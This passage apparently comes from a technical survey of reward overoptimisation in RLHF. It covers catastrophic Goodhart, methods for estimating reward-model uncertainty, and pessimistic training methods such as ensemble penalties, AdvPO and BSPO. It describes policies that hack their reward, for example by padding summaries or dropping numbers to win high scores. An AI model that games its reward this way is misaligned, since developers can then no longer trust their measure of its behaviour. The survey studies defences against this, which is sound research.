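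Suppose a reward model's scores for the reference policy's responses exceed t with probability 1/t³, for t at least 1. A new policy follows the reference except that one response in 100,000 has a score above a million. Those responses score 1.5 million on average, so the average estimated reward rises by 15. The new policy's KL divergence from the reference is 0.0003 nats. If the scores were Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the same KL divergence could raise the average by at most 0.024.

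If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the new policy changes their average by at most 0.00001. Making the hacked answers rarer and their scores higher keeps the estimated gain the same but shrinks the KL divergence further. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies have arbitrarily high estimated reward and KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true reward is not heavy-tailed, its average under these policies approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people optimise it.

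Heavy-tailed overestimates also break the worst-case argument for the KL penalty. They make E_ref[exp(ε/β)] infinite for every β, so the argument no longer guarantees anything about the true reward. The usual formula for the optimal policy also fails because the normalising constant Z is infinite.

Errors with light tails can be harmless. Kwa and colleagues prove that if such errors are independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. This can fail when the errors depend on the true reward. In one of their examples, the true reward is standard Gaussian, and the error has standard deviation 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Selecting ever higher scores then favours mediocre responses with large errors, so the true reward stops improving. Kwa and colleagues give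 its limit as 0, but the correct value is 1, because responses near the top of the noisy range are the most likely to pass a high threshold.

They also tested two reward models, Starling-7B-alpha and one based on Pythia-1.4B. The scores mostly looked Gaussian, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that Starling would score unusually highly. A policy using the best one in 1% of its answers would gain only 0.026 in average score at a KL divergence of 13 nats, so they found no catastrophic case in this search.

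These tests suggest that heavy tails were not the main cause of overoptimisation in the models of that time. Kwa and colleagues think the decline Gao and colleagues measured came from dependence between the errors and the true reward. Bounding rewards prevents the catastrophic case, though it may distort the objective if true outcomes are heavy-tailed, as profits are.

### Why the results disagree

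| Work | What it scores | Assumption about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | True reward minus the KL penalty | Bounded rewards; the true reward is a candidate |
| Ji and colleagues | True reward minus the KL penalty | Sub-Gaussian noise in observed rewards |
| Kang | True reward of the top-ranked response | The true reward is a candidate; a fixed margin |
| Huang and colleagues | True reward alone | Bounded rewards; the best penalised policy is a candidate |
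| Kwa and colleagues | True reward alone | Reward errors with heavy or light tails |

Including the KL term in the score makes learning easier because the target stays near the reference policy. Including it is reasonable when developers value the reference policy's behaviour for its own sake. If they use the penalty only to guard against reward errors, the true reward is the better measure.

A policy that comes within ε of the best penalised score can still fall short of another policy π′ by as much as ε + β·KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) in true reward. Suppose π′ always gives a response that the reference gives 1% of the time, so its KL divergence is 4.6. Keeping β·KL below 0.05 requires β of about 0.011, which makes exp(η) about 10⁴⁰ and leaves the greedy guarantee with no practical value. The χPO bound depends on C_π′, which is 100 here, so limiting the loss to 0.05 takes about 40,000 comparisons, multiplied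 by the constants and the logarithm in the theorem.

Developers can also weaken the penalty without changing β, by resetting the reference to the latest policy during training. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, can drive the best response's probability close to zero while the average reward is still rising, even with exact gradients and a KL penalty. Recovery can then take exponentially many steps, and resetting the reference avoids this problem. But if the reward estimate stays the same, each round that is solved exactly multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(R/β), so ten rounds at β = 0.5 give the same policy as one round at β = 0.05. In that case, resets help the optimiser find the best response but also increase the effect of any errors in the reward estimate.

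## How well can the uncertainty of a reward model be measured?

Developers can measure, with little compute, the part of a reward model's uncertainty that comes from random starting weights or a limited number of comparisons. These measurements do not detect errors that all the developers' reward models share, which can be large on the unfamiliar text that policy training produces. A penalty based on the measurements therefore protects against only some of the reward model's errors.

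### Estimators that compare several models

A full ensemble has K separately trained reward models, and the standard deviation of their scores is the uncertainty u. Methods that need less compute share most of the network among the models.

| Method | What differs between members | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | All the weights | K networks to train, store and run |
| Several heads | Small output layers on one network | One network and K small layers |
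| Low-rank adapters | Small changes to every layer | One stored network, but K runs per response |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Random masks on one network's features | One network, with K passes through its last layer |

Banerjee and colleagues measured disagreement among ten heads on one shared network. They first trained a complete reward model, based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2B, which took 51 hours on four graphics processors. They then added nine heads, froze the network and trained only the ten heads, which took another 7 hours. The heads have 20,480 weights in total, and the ensemble takes up 9.3 GB, compared with about 90 GB for ten separate models. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the sevenfold difference in training time to freezing the network, but the second stage also had half as many steps, so each step was only about 3.6 times faster.

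Low-rank adapters (LoRA) leave the original weights fixed and add the product of two thin matrices to each layer. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and outputs, an adapter of rank 16 has 65,536 weights, 1.6% of the layer's 4.2 million. Ensemble members with separate adapters can learn different features, whereas heads on a frozen network can only combine the same features differently.

Monte Carlo dropout repeats the calculation, each time setting a different random selection of features to zero. It needs only one trained model, but the spread of the results depends on the share of features dropped, which the developer chooses.

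### The Bayesian last layer

A Bayesian last layer also needs only one model. Let z be the network's final features for a response, and let the estimated reward be θ·z. The method starts with a Gaussian prior on θ with variance 1/c in every direction. It then approximates the posterior by a Gaussian with the same peak and the same curvature there (a Laplace approximation). With zᵢ⁺ and zᵢ⁻ as the features of the preferred and rejected responses in comparison i, this gives

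H = c·I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) · (zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻)(zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻)ᵀ

u(x, y) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of the choice that the annotator made. A comparison is most informative when the model considers the two responses evenly matched, because pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) then reaches its maximum of 1/4. With 2,048 features, H has about 4 million entries, so a computer can easily store and invert it.

*RewardUQ* leaves out the factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) so that H can be updated with little computation as new comparisons arrive. The data's contribution to H is then at least four times too large, so u is at most half its proper size wherever the data outweigh the prior. A larger confidence multiplier could compensate, but *RewardUQ* uses a smaller one for this method, 0.5 compared with 2 for heads and dropout.

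The formula for u can also greatly overstate the uncertainty that matters for choosing between two responses. Suppose their features are (1, 0) and (1, 1), c is 0.01, and annotators have made 400 comparisons between evenly matched responses whose features differ by (0, 1). Then H is diagonal with entries 0.01 and about 100. Each response has u = 10, because no comparison tests the first feature. But that feature is the same for both responses and cancels in the difference, whose standard error is

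√((z − z′)ᵀH⁻¹(z − z′)) = 0.1

An advantage of this method is that u grows steadily as features move in a direction the comparisons have not tested. However, the method takes the features as given, so if the network assigns a strange response the same features as a familiar one, u will be small for both.

### Conformal and prompted intervals

Conformal prediction turns any reward estimate into an interval with a coverage guarantee. It requires n calibration responses with known true rewards, such as careful human ratings, which comparisons alone do not provide. For a target coverage of 1 − α, the developer sorts the absolute errors of the estimates on these responses and takes the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The interval for a new response is its estimated reward plus or minus that error. If the new response comes from the same distribution as the calibration responses,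 its error is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1, so the interval contains the true reward with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 calibration responses and 90% coverage, the developer uses the 90th smallest error.

This basic interval has the same width for every response, so subtracting the half-width from the reward does not change the policy. The usual remedy is to divide each calibration error by the uncertainty estimate u before sorting, which gives an interval of the form R ± q·u. Conformal prediction then determines q, but u still has to come from another method.

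The guarantee also no longer holds once training changes the policy. Reweighting the calibration responses by π/π_ref can correct for this in principle, but for whole texts these ratios vary so much that a few responses would carry nearly all the weight.

Prompting a language model for a reward interval requires no reward-model training. Banerjee and colleagues did this in their 2025 experiments, treating the reward as uniform over the interval [a, b], which gives a variance of (b − a)²/12. An interval from 40 to 70 therefore has a standard deviation of 8.7. The prompt asked for a wider interval where readers were likely to disagree, so the interval need not be wider where the language model is likely to be wrong. The experiments could not test whether the intervals were accurate because they used the midpoints as the true rewards.

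### How much ten reward heads disagree

Banerjee and colleagues measured how much their ten heads disagreed on the four parts of RewardBench. Scores were on a scale from 1 to 20. The last column of the table gives the correlation between a head's errors on the two answers to a prompt, calculated here from the mean variances on the assumption that both answers have the same variance.

| Test set | Median variance of one score | Median variance of the difference between two answers | Implied correlation |
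|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 | 0.72 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.53 | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A variance of 4 means that scores for the same answer typically differ from their average by about 2 points. Most of this variation is a harmless offset that cancels when two answers are compared. On Reasoning, the mean variance of the difference between two answers' scores is 0.09, about a hundredth of what independent errors would give. A penalty based on raw scores would therefore imply high uncertainty about choices on which the heads almost completely agree.

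Banerjee and colleagues describe the models as independently trained, but the heads share a frozen network, learned from the same comparisons in the same order, and differ mainly in their starting weights. Training a linear head on fixed features is a convex problem, so with enough training the heads would agree on every reward difference that the comparisons determine. Their disagreement comes from stopping early and from directions that the comparisons don't test, including the offsets. This disagreement doesn't include any uncertainty about the features.

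### What an ensemble cannot see

Suppose each of K reward models has an error with variance 1, and any two errors have correlation ρ. Each error then behaves like a shared part with variance ρ plus a separate part with variance 1 − ρ. The shared part moves every score equally, so the expected sample variance is only 1 − ρ. Averaging reduces the separate parts but not the shared one, which leaves the average with an error variance of

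ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

For five models with ρ = 0.8, the scores have a variance of about 0.2, but their average has an error variance of 0.84. Subtracting 1.64 times the standard deviation of the scores from their average therefore gives a lower bound that holds about 79% of the time instead of 95%. Adding models barely reduces the error variance, which cannot fall below 0.8.

The worst-case rule has a similar weakness, because it overrates a response whenever all the models do. Five models with independent, symmetric errors all overrate a response with probability 1/32, or 3%. For Gaussian errors with correlation 0.5, the probability is 17%. Each error is then proportional to C + Sₖ, where C and the five Sₖ are independent standard Gaussian variables. All five errors are positive exactly when −C is the smallest of the six values −C, S₁, …, S₅, which has probability 1/6. At a correlation of 0.8,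 the probability that all five models overrate the response is about 29%.

An ensemble's variance cannot detect a bias that all the models share, because adding the same amount to every model's score leaves the variance unchanged. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, optimising against it leads to the policy that is optimal for the biased average reward.

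### Pretraining seeds and shared mistakes

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much the source of variation between reward models matters. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed within each size. For each task, they then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant and summarising news articles accurately.

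The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data from the training distribution. For Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But their scores differed much more on text that one of them had selected. The summary that one of these models scored highest out of 64 received an average score of 2.88 from that model, 2.63 from models that shared its pretraining run, and 2.35 from models from other runs. Varying only the fine-tuning seed therefore revealed less than half as much overestimation as varying the pretraining seed. Two models scored the same summary highest 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% if they did not.

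Eisenstein and colleagues next built ensembles of five reward models and used a larger reward model as the judge. The table shows how often the judge scored the selected Reddit summary above one from the reference policy.

| Reward used to pick the best of 64 summaries | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% |
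| Five pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds, lowest score | 88.3% |

Averaging reward models with different fine-tuning seeds raised the win rate by 2.0 points, and using different pretraining seeds instead added another 2.7. Penalising disagreement slightly lowered the win rate at this size but raised it by one point for the smallest models. The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it probably shared some of their errors. A separate language model that was not trained on those comparisons detected more overoptimisation in the policies trained by reinforcement learning.

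During that training, the reward models' rankings of the policy's answers became less alike, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Disagreement therefore gave some warning that the policy had moved into unfamiliar text. It gave no warning of several habits that all the reward models favoured:

- The assistant answered with a list about half the time. Lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the data.
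- Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest stretch they shared with the original post. Annotators had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying.
- News summaries trained for accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which avoids errors by saying less.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain this with an earlier finding that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong way. They expect dropout to have the same problem and recommend methods that explicitly represent how far a response is from the training comparisons. They also released their 15 pretrained models, so others can build such an ensemble without repeating the pretraining, which takes most of the compute.

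### Noise in small ensembles

Even when errors are independent, a few scores give a poor estimate of their variance. If K scores are Gaussian with true variance σ² and sample variance s², then (K − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, so the relative standard error of s² is √(2/(K − 1)). When a method divides by the variance, the weight depends on 1/s², which is on average too large by a factor of (K − 1)/(K − 3).

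| Models | Relative error of the variance | Average of σ²/s² | Value that σ²/s² exceeds for 1 response in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | Infinite | 19.5 |
| 5 | 71% | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 47% | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 32% | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The damage comes from the few responses whose scores happen to be close together and so receive far too much weight. An average factor of 2 would do no harm if it applied equally to every response. The overweighted responses explain why weighting by variances from three models did worse than ignoring uncertainty in Banerjee and colleagues' simulations. In their fine-tuning runs, they limited the problem by raising the lowest tenth of recent variance estimates to a common minimum.

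Subtracting an uncertainty penalty is also vulnerable to optimisation, which favours responses with a small measured variance. If 100 responses all have a true variance of 1 and five reward models score each one, the lowest of the 100 variance estimates is typically about 0.06. The policy therefore selects responses whose uncertainty is underestimated, which is another winner's curse.

### Comparing the estimators

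*RewardUQ* compares four uncertainty estimators: 20 small heads, eight LoRA adapters, 20 dropout masks and a Bayesian last layer. The base models were either general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork models already trained on about 26 million comparisons. The researchers trained the estimators on three datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. Because of the cost, they tried adapters and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

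Their ranking score counts a choice as confident if the two responses' reward intervals do not overlap. If a is the accuracy, C the share of pairs with a confident correct choice and W the share with a confident wrong one, the score is

C/(a + 0.2(1 − a)) − W/((1 − a) + 0.2a)

Of the estimators, the Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings, but the small heads did better on one dataset. The size and previous training of the base model mattered more than the choice of estimator. Heads and Bayesian last layers did much better on the Skywork models, whose features already suited the task. On the general models, adapters and dropout did better, since both also train the network itself. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

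The ranking score can favour overconfidence. Suppose two reward models are both 80% accurate. One is confident and right on 40% of pairs, and confident and wrong on 5%, so it scores 0.34. The other is confident on every pair and scores 0.40, although its confident choices are wrong far more often.

The researchers also measured calibration, meaning how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives the first response a 70% chance of winning in a set of pairs, that response should win in about 70% of them. The average gap was typically below 10 percentage points. The error in the upper and lower bounds on these probabilities was typically below 4 points, though it rose sharply for small heads on the 32-billion-parameter model.

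The measure for the bounds is lenient because it counts only how far an observed frequency falls outside them. Calibrated predictions with zero-width intervals would have no error, and neither would intervals that span 0 to 1. A low error therefore does not show that the intervals have the right width.

RewardBench also differs only mildly from the training data. It contains no answers from a policy trained against the reward model under test, so good calibration on RewardBench is weak evidence of good calibration on the responses where a penalty matters most. The shared mistakes that Eisenstein and colleagues found suggest that calibration can be much worse on those responses.

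### Annotators who differ in reliability

The estimators described so far treat all annotators alike. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) allows their reliability to differ. It multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a reliability s, which depends on annotator characteristics such as age and familiarity with language models. For a reward gap of 1, an annotator with s = 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, and one with s = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time.

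Estimating reliability widens the confidence intervals, because one-sided choices could come from a large reward gap or from reliable annotators. In terms of Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine a parameter, the information about the reward weights θ falls from I_θθ to

I_θθ − I_θγ · I_γγ⁻¹ · I_γθ

where γ stands for the reliability parameters. In simulations with 200 to 600 comparisons, the nominal 95% intervals for rewards contained the truth 92% to 95% of the time. The simulated annotators followed the assumed model exactly, so this tests the statistics and not whether people behave that way.

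Liu and colleagues then used 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, which has 1,500 annotators. In one example, two film reviews had estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the difference ran from −1.138 to 1.183. Ranking the reviews by their estimates alone would not have shown this uncertainty.

However, they calculated that interval by adding the two rewards' variances, on the grounds that different language models had written the reviews. Both estimates use the same fitted weights θ, so their errors are not independent. The correct variance depends on the difference between the reviews' features, as in the last-layer example, and can be far smaller than the sum.

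Their model also assumes that all annotators share one true reward. If half of them prefer long answers and half prefer short ones, the model can fit the data by giving one group a negative reliability, as if that group kept choosing the worse answer. The interval around the estimated reward could then be narrow even though half the annotators have the opposite preference.

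## What has happened when language models were trained with pessimistic rewards?

In experiments on policies with up to about 7 billion parameters, pessimistic rewards have usually reduced overoptimisation, especially when combined with a KL penalty. There is less evidence that people prefer the resulting answers, because most of the experiments used another reward model as the true reward. Some of the newest proposals, from 2026, have been tested with almost no policy training.

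### Ensemble penalties under PPO

Coste and colleagues tested the ensemble rules in 2023 by repeating the design of Gao and colleagues with open models. The policy was Pythia-1.4B. The gold model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. The proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and each ensemble had five members that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

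Without a KL penalty, the worst-case rule (WCO) and the variance penalty (UWO) reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) stopped it with no notable loss of gold reward. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed β = 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

At every β tested with noisy labels, WCO and UWO matched or beat the average result for a single reward model. Tuning β separately for each method therefore could not have put the single model ahead in this experiment, although most of the comparisons used one PPO seed. The advantage was largest when β was small. Some of it comes from having five reward models, but simply averaging their rewards gave less protection than WCO or UWO. With noisy labels, averaging did best at β = 0.1, ten times the best value for WCO and UWO.

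Disagreement among noisy reward models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on their mean, but only about 20% under uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO) with λ = 0.1. UWO directly penalises disagreement, so the gold score is better evidence that it works. Ensembles of four and five models performed similarly, while ensembles of three did noticeably worse. The gains remained when the reward models were about as large as the policy.

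### Disagreement between adapters

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced the full ensemble with five low-rank adapters on one reward model. They subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation of the five scores from the reward and kept a KL penalty.

Adapters that start from the same network tend to agree too much, so the training loss also includes a term that rewards diversity. This term stacks the adapters' input matrices into one matrix and rewards a high ratio of nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) to Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). For five adapters whose input matrices each have a single row of length 1, the ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and √5, or about 2.2, if they are all perpendicular. Random rows in thousands of dimensions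 are already nearly perpendicular, so the term probably works mainly by preventing training from aligning them. It does not ensure that the adapters' scores differ where the scores are wrong.

The experiment on summarising Reddit posts used a policy with 1.3 billion parameters, a reward model with 350 million and a gold model with 6 billion. Training on the ensemble's mean score led to clear overoptimisation. Adding the uncertainty penalty removed it across four seeds, raising the gold score while lowering the estimated score. Both policies used the same kind of ensemble, so the comparison isolates the effect of the penalty.

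The second task was to act as a helpful assistant, with a 7-billion-parameter policy and reward model. The penalised method again had a higher gold score than ordinary RLHF, but here the baseline used a fully fine-tuned reward model. The adapter ensemble was more accurate than that model on held-out comparisons (72.0% compared with 68.5%), so a better reward model may explain part of the gain.

Zhai and colleagues also report slightly better calibration, but their calibration errors are close to 0.5. By their definition, a model that gave every pair a 50% probability would have an error of about 0.2, so these figures are little evidence of whether the uncertainty was accurate. They acknowledge that the method can penalise good answers too heavily when they differ only slightly from the training data.

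### An adversary that changes the last layer

AdvPO needs only one reward model. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, keep the network's final features e(x, y) fixed and treat the weights φ of the last layer as uncertain. An imagined adversary can choose any weights in the ellipsoid

(φ − φ̂)ᵀM(φ − φ̂) ≤ b²

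where φ̂ is the vector of trained weights and b sets the degree of caution. The matrix M is the sum of eeᵀ over all responses in the preference data, plus a small multiple of the identity.

Let g be the average features of the policy's responses minus those of a set of reference responses, such as good answers written by people. The policy's estimated gain is φ̂·g. By the same Cauchy-Schwarz argument as for the ellipsoid of rewards, the adversary's best choice is

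φ = φ̂ − b · M⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

which lowers the gain by b√(gᵀM⁻¹g). PPO trains on the rewards that these weights give, with the usual KL penalty, and the weights change as the policy does.

Suppose two features each have a trained weight of 1. The data test the first well and the second poorly, so M⁻¹ is diagonal with entries 0.01 and 1. If the policy has raised the average of each feature by 1 and b = 2, the adversary lowers the first weight only to 0.98 but the second to −0.99, so responses now lose reward for having more of the second feature. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less conservative than penalising each response separately, because the adversary must choose one set of weights for the whole policy.

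However, M can overstate how much the comparisons reveal. Suppose the two answers in each pair are similar in length, but some prompts have long answers and others have short ones. Under M, length counts as well tested because it varies across the data, even though no comparison tests whether longer answers are better. The policy could then exploit an error in the weight for length with little penalty.

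In a simulation with a 7-billion-parameter policy and reward model and a 13-billion-parameter gold model, PPO overoptimised on both datasets, while AdvPO stayed close to the reference policy and kept a high gold score. The last-layer uncertainty estimate tracked the gap between estimated and gold rewards more closely than the estimate from an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models.

Zhang and colleagues then trained on human preferences and compared answers using GPT-4 together with human labelling. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost; most of the rest were ties. HH is a set of assistant conversations from Anthropic, and TL;DR is a set of Reddit posts to summarise.

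| Opponent | HH: won / lost | TL;DR: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 20 | 75 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 25 | 55 / 39 |
| Three-model ensemble, penalty per response | 43 / 30.5 | 77 / 20 |
| Adapter ensemble, penalty per response | 65.5 / 19 | 84 / 16 |
| Last-layer uncertainty, penalty per response | 36 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

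Much of AdvPO's large win over PPO on TL;DR comes from the reference responses, since AdvPO beat its own version without them by the same margin. AdvPO has a smaller lead over PPO with reference responses, which is the fairer baseline. The rounding of the percentages suggests 200 comparisons for HH and 100 for TL;DR. With those sample sizes, two equally good methods would show a gap at least this large about 7% of the time on HH and 12% on TL;DR. Together, the two results favour AdvPO, but not decisively.

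The adapter ensemble, the kind of method Zhai and colleagues proposed, performed worst. Zhang and colleagues built two versions of it and reported the better one for each dataset. The result casts doubt on how well adapter disagreement works outside the original experiments, although researchers rarely tune a rival method as carefully as their own.

### A supervised loss as a pessimistic reward

With DPO, there is no separate reward to penalise. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, show that adding an ordinary supervised loss to DPO has the effect of a pessimistic reward. Their derivation starts with an adversary who chooses a reward function r to minimise

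w · (E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)) + L(r)

Here L(r) is the usual loss for fitting the comparisons, the baseline policy produces responses that the data cover well, and w sets the adversary's strength. The adversary chooses a reward function r that gives the trained policy a low reward, subject to a penalty for contradicting the data. The learner then picks the policy that does best against this adversary.

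Under regularity conditions on the reward functions, the order of the two choices does not matter, so the adversary can choose first. The best policy for a given r is the KL optimum π_r, with a penalised reward of β log Z. Because r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z, for any baseline response y₀,

β log Z(x) − r(x, y₀) = −β log(π_r(y₀ | x) / π_ref(y₀ | x))

The adversary's problem is therefore to minimise the DPO loss minus wβ times the average log-probability of the baseline responses. The second term is a supervised loss that trains the policy to imitate those responses. In practice, Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline.

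Their example has three possible responses, a, b and c, with true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and the only comparison prefers a to b. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever b has probability zero, however the rest is split between a and c. An even split gives an average true reward of 0.5, compared with 0.675 for the reference policy. The supervised term rules this out by raising the probability of a to 100%.

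The theorem bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of any policy that the data cover. The bound shrinks as 1/√N for N comparisons, but it includes a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range. The regularity conditions hold for linear rewards, for example, but are hard to justify for neural networks. In the theory, w also shrinks as the dataset grows, whereas the experiments fixed it at 0.005.

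Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma. GPT-4 preferred the new method's answers to DPO's in 56% and 54% of comparisons. With 150 comparisons each, the standard error is about 4 points, so neither result is clearly different from 50%. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10, the new method scored 7.38 to DPO's 7.28 on the Mistral model and 7.92 to 7.69 on the Gemma model. Both methods used the same β, so the experiment does not show whether tuning β for DPO would close the gap. Liu and colleagues also found that preferred responses kept a higher probability during training, but the supervised loss raises that probability directly.

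Meta used this form of pessimism to train its production Llama 3 models. Its 2024 report describes DPO with an added log-likelihood loss on the preferred responses, weighted by 0.2. Meta added the loss to stabilise training, preserve the format of answers and stop the probability of preferred responses from falling, not to address reward uncertainty. Employees of ByteDance and Xiaohongshu co-wrote several of the papers in this section, but those papers describe research experiments rather than products.

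The χPO guarantee of Huang and colleagues assumes that the compared responses came from the reference policy, and Liu and colleagues assume a baseline policy that the data cover. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) develops a pessimistic form of DPO that needs neither assumption. It would therefore suit public datasets, which often mix responses from many models. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead makes the reward model itself pessimistic.

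### Keeping to familiar tokens

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces BSPO, a method that penalises unfamiliar text instead of disagreement. BSPO gives the reward model a second output that predicts the next token in the preference data. A token counts as supported if this output gives it a positive probability.

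PPO normally estimates the value of each partial response, which is the reward the policy can expect if it continues from there. BSPO replaces this value with the lowest possible one whenever the latest token is unsupported, so the policy learns to avoid such tokens. If a policy uses only supported tokens, their values are the same as in ordinary PPO. An ensemble penalty, by contrast, changes the reward of familiar responses too.

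Dai and colleagues tested whether unsupported tokens indicate unreliable rewards. They compared the policy's responses with those of the initial model and checked whether the proxy and gold models scored the same one higher. This happened in 75.9% of pairs when the responses contained only supported tokens, but in 58.1% when they contained unsupported ones. Such responses became more common during training, so part of this difference may come from the policy learning to exploit the proxy.

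The main experiments used Alpaca-7B as the policy, proxy reward models with 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters, and a gold reward model based on Llama-3 8B. BSPO reached the highest gold score with all three proxies, and its gold score kept rising as the estimated reward rose. Most baselines overoptimised, including ensembles of four reward models with the WCO and UWO rules. Another baseline capped the estimated reward, but the gold score continued to change after the estimate reached the cap.

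Dai and colleagues also tried several KL coefficients. With the KL penalty, the gold score kept rising only while the policy stayed near the initial policy, whereas a policy trained with BSPO could move further without overoptimising. This is the most direct evidence that knowing which responses the data cover can be more useful than only limiting distance from the initial policy. It does not settle the comparison with ensembles, because Dai and colleagues list the KL penalty and the ensembles as separate baselines, and Coste and colleagues had found that ensembles worked best when combined with a KL penalty.

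The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the experiments might suggest. Training provably converges to the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that use only supported tokens. The estimates still contain errors on familiar text, where the proxy ranked about a quarter of pairs differently from the gold model.

A language model also gives every token a positive probability, so any practical version needs a threshold below which a token counts as unsupported. If the threshold wrongly flagged one ordinary token in a thousand, about 23% of 256-token responses would contain at least one flagged token. A strict threshold could therefore discourage rare names, unusual phrasing and good ideas that are missing from the preference data.

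### Worst-case DPO

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, apply a lower confidence bound to a policy that DPO has already trained. If κ(x, y) is the possible error in a response's reward, the worst-case policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π_DPO(y | x) · exp(−κ(x, y)/β)

The formula only reweights the existing policy, so it requires no retraining. The weights are sensitive to κ. With β = 0.1, an extra 0.3 of uncertainty reduces a response's odds by a factor of 20.

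To calculate κ, Ahmed and colleagues draw a graph for each prompt, with responses as points and comparisons as links. A response with few links to the others has a large κ. The theorem requires the graph to be connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons joins any two responses.

Language-model datasets often contain only one comparison per prompt. The two responses then have the same κ by symmetry, so the penalty cancels between them. The theorem does not cover other responses the model might write, because the graph contains only these two. Using the method on language models would require sharing information between prompts, for example through the features of a reward model.

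In a small grid world, the method increased the average return from 0.570 to 0.609 and reduced constraint violations by 73%. The language-model test used Qwen2.5-0.5B and a different score, based on how ambiguous each preference pair was for the model. Preference accuracy stayed at 58%, while the average gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses rose from 22.0 to at most 23.1.

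If the ambiguity score has one value per prompt, as its description suggests, it cancels when the probabilities are normalised, and the policy does not change. The average gap could still rise because ambiguous pairs, which have small gaps, would get less weight. The test is therefore not evidence that worst-case DPO improves a language model's answers.

### Uncertainty-weighted GRPO

GRPO converts the rewards for a group of responses to one prompt into advantages, which determine how strongly training encourages or discourages each response. The standard advantage is (R − m)/s, where R is the response's reward and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. A response with a mistakenly high reward can therefore receive a large advantage and, by raising the mean, make good responses look worse than average.

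Pan and colleagues propose UARM, which trains a reward model to predict quantiles of the reward and uses conformal prediction to turn them into an interval for each response. They convert the width of the interval into a noise variance v. They then subtract the group's average noise variance from s² to estimate the variance of the true rewards, t², and use the advantage

t²/(t² + v) · (R − m)/t

Responses with wide intervals have a smaller effect on training. If the average noise variance is larger than s², the estimate t² is close to zero and the whole group has almost no effect.

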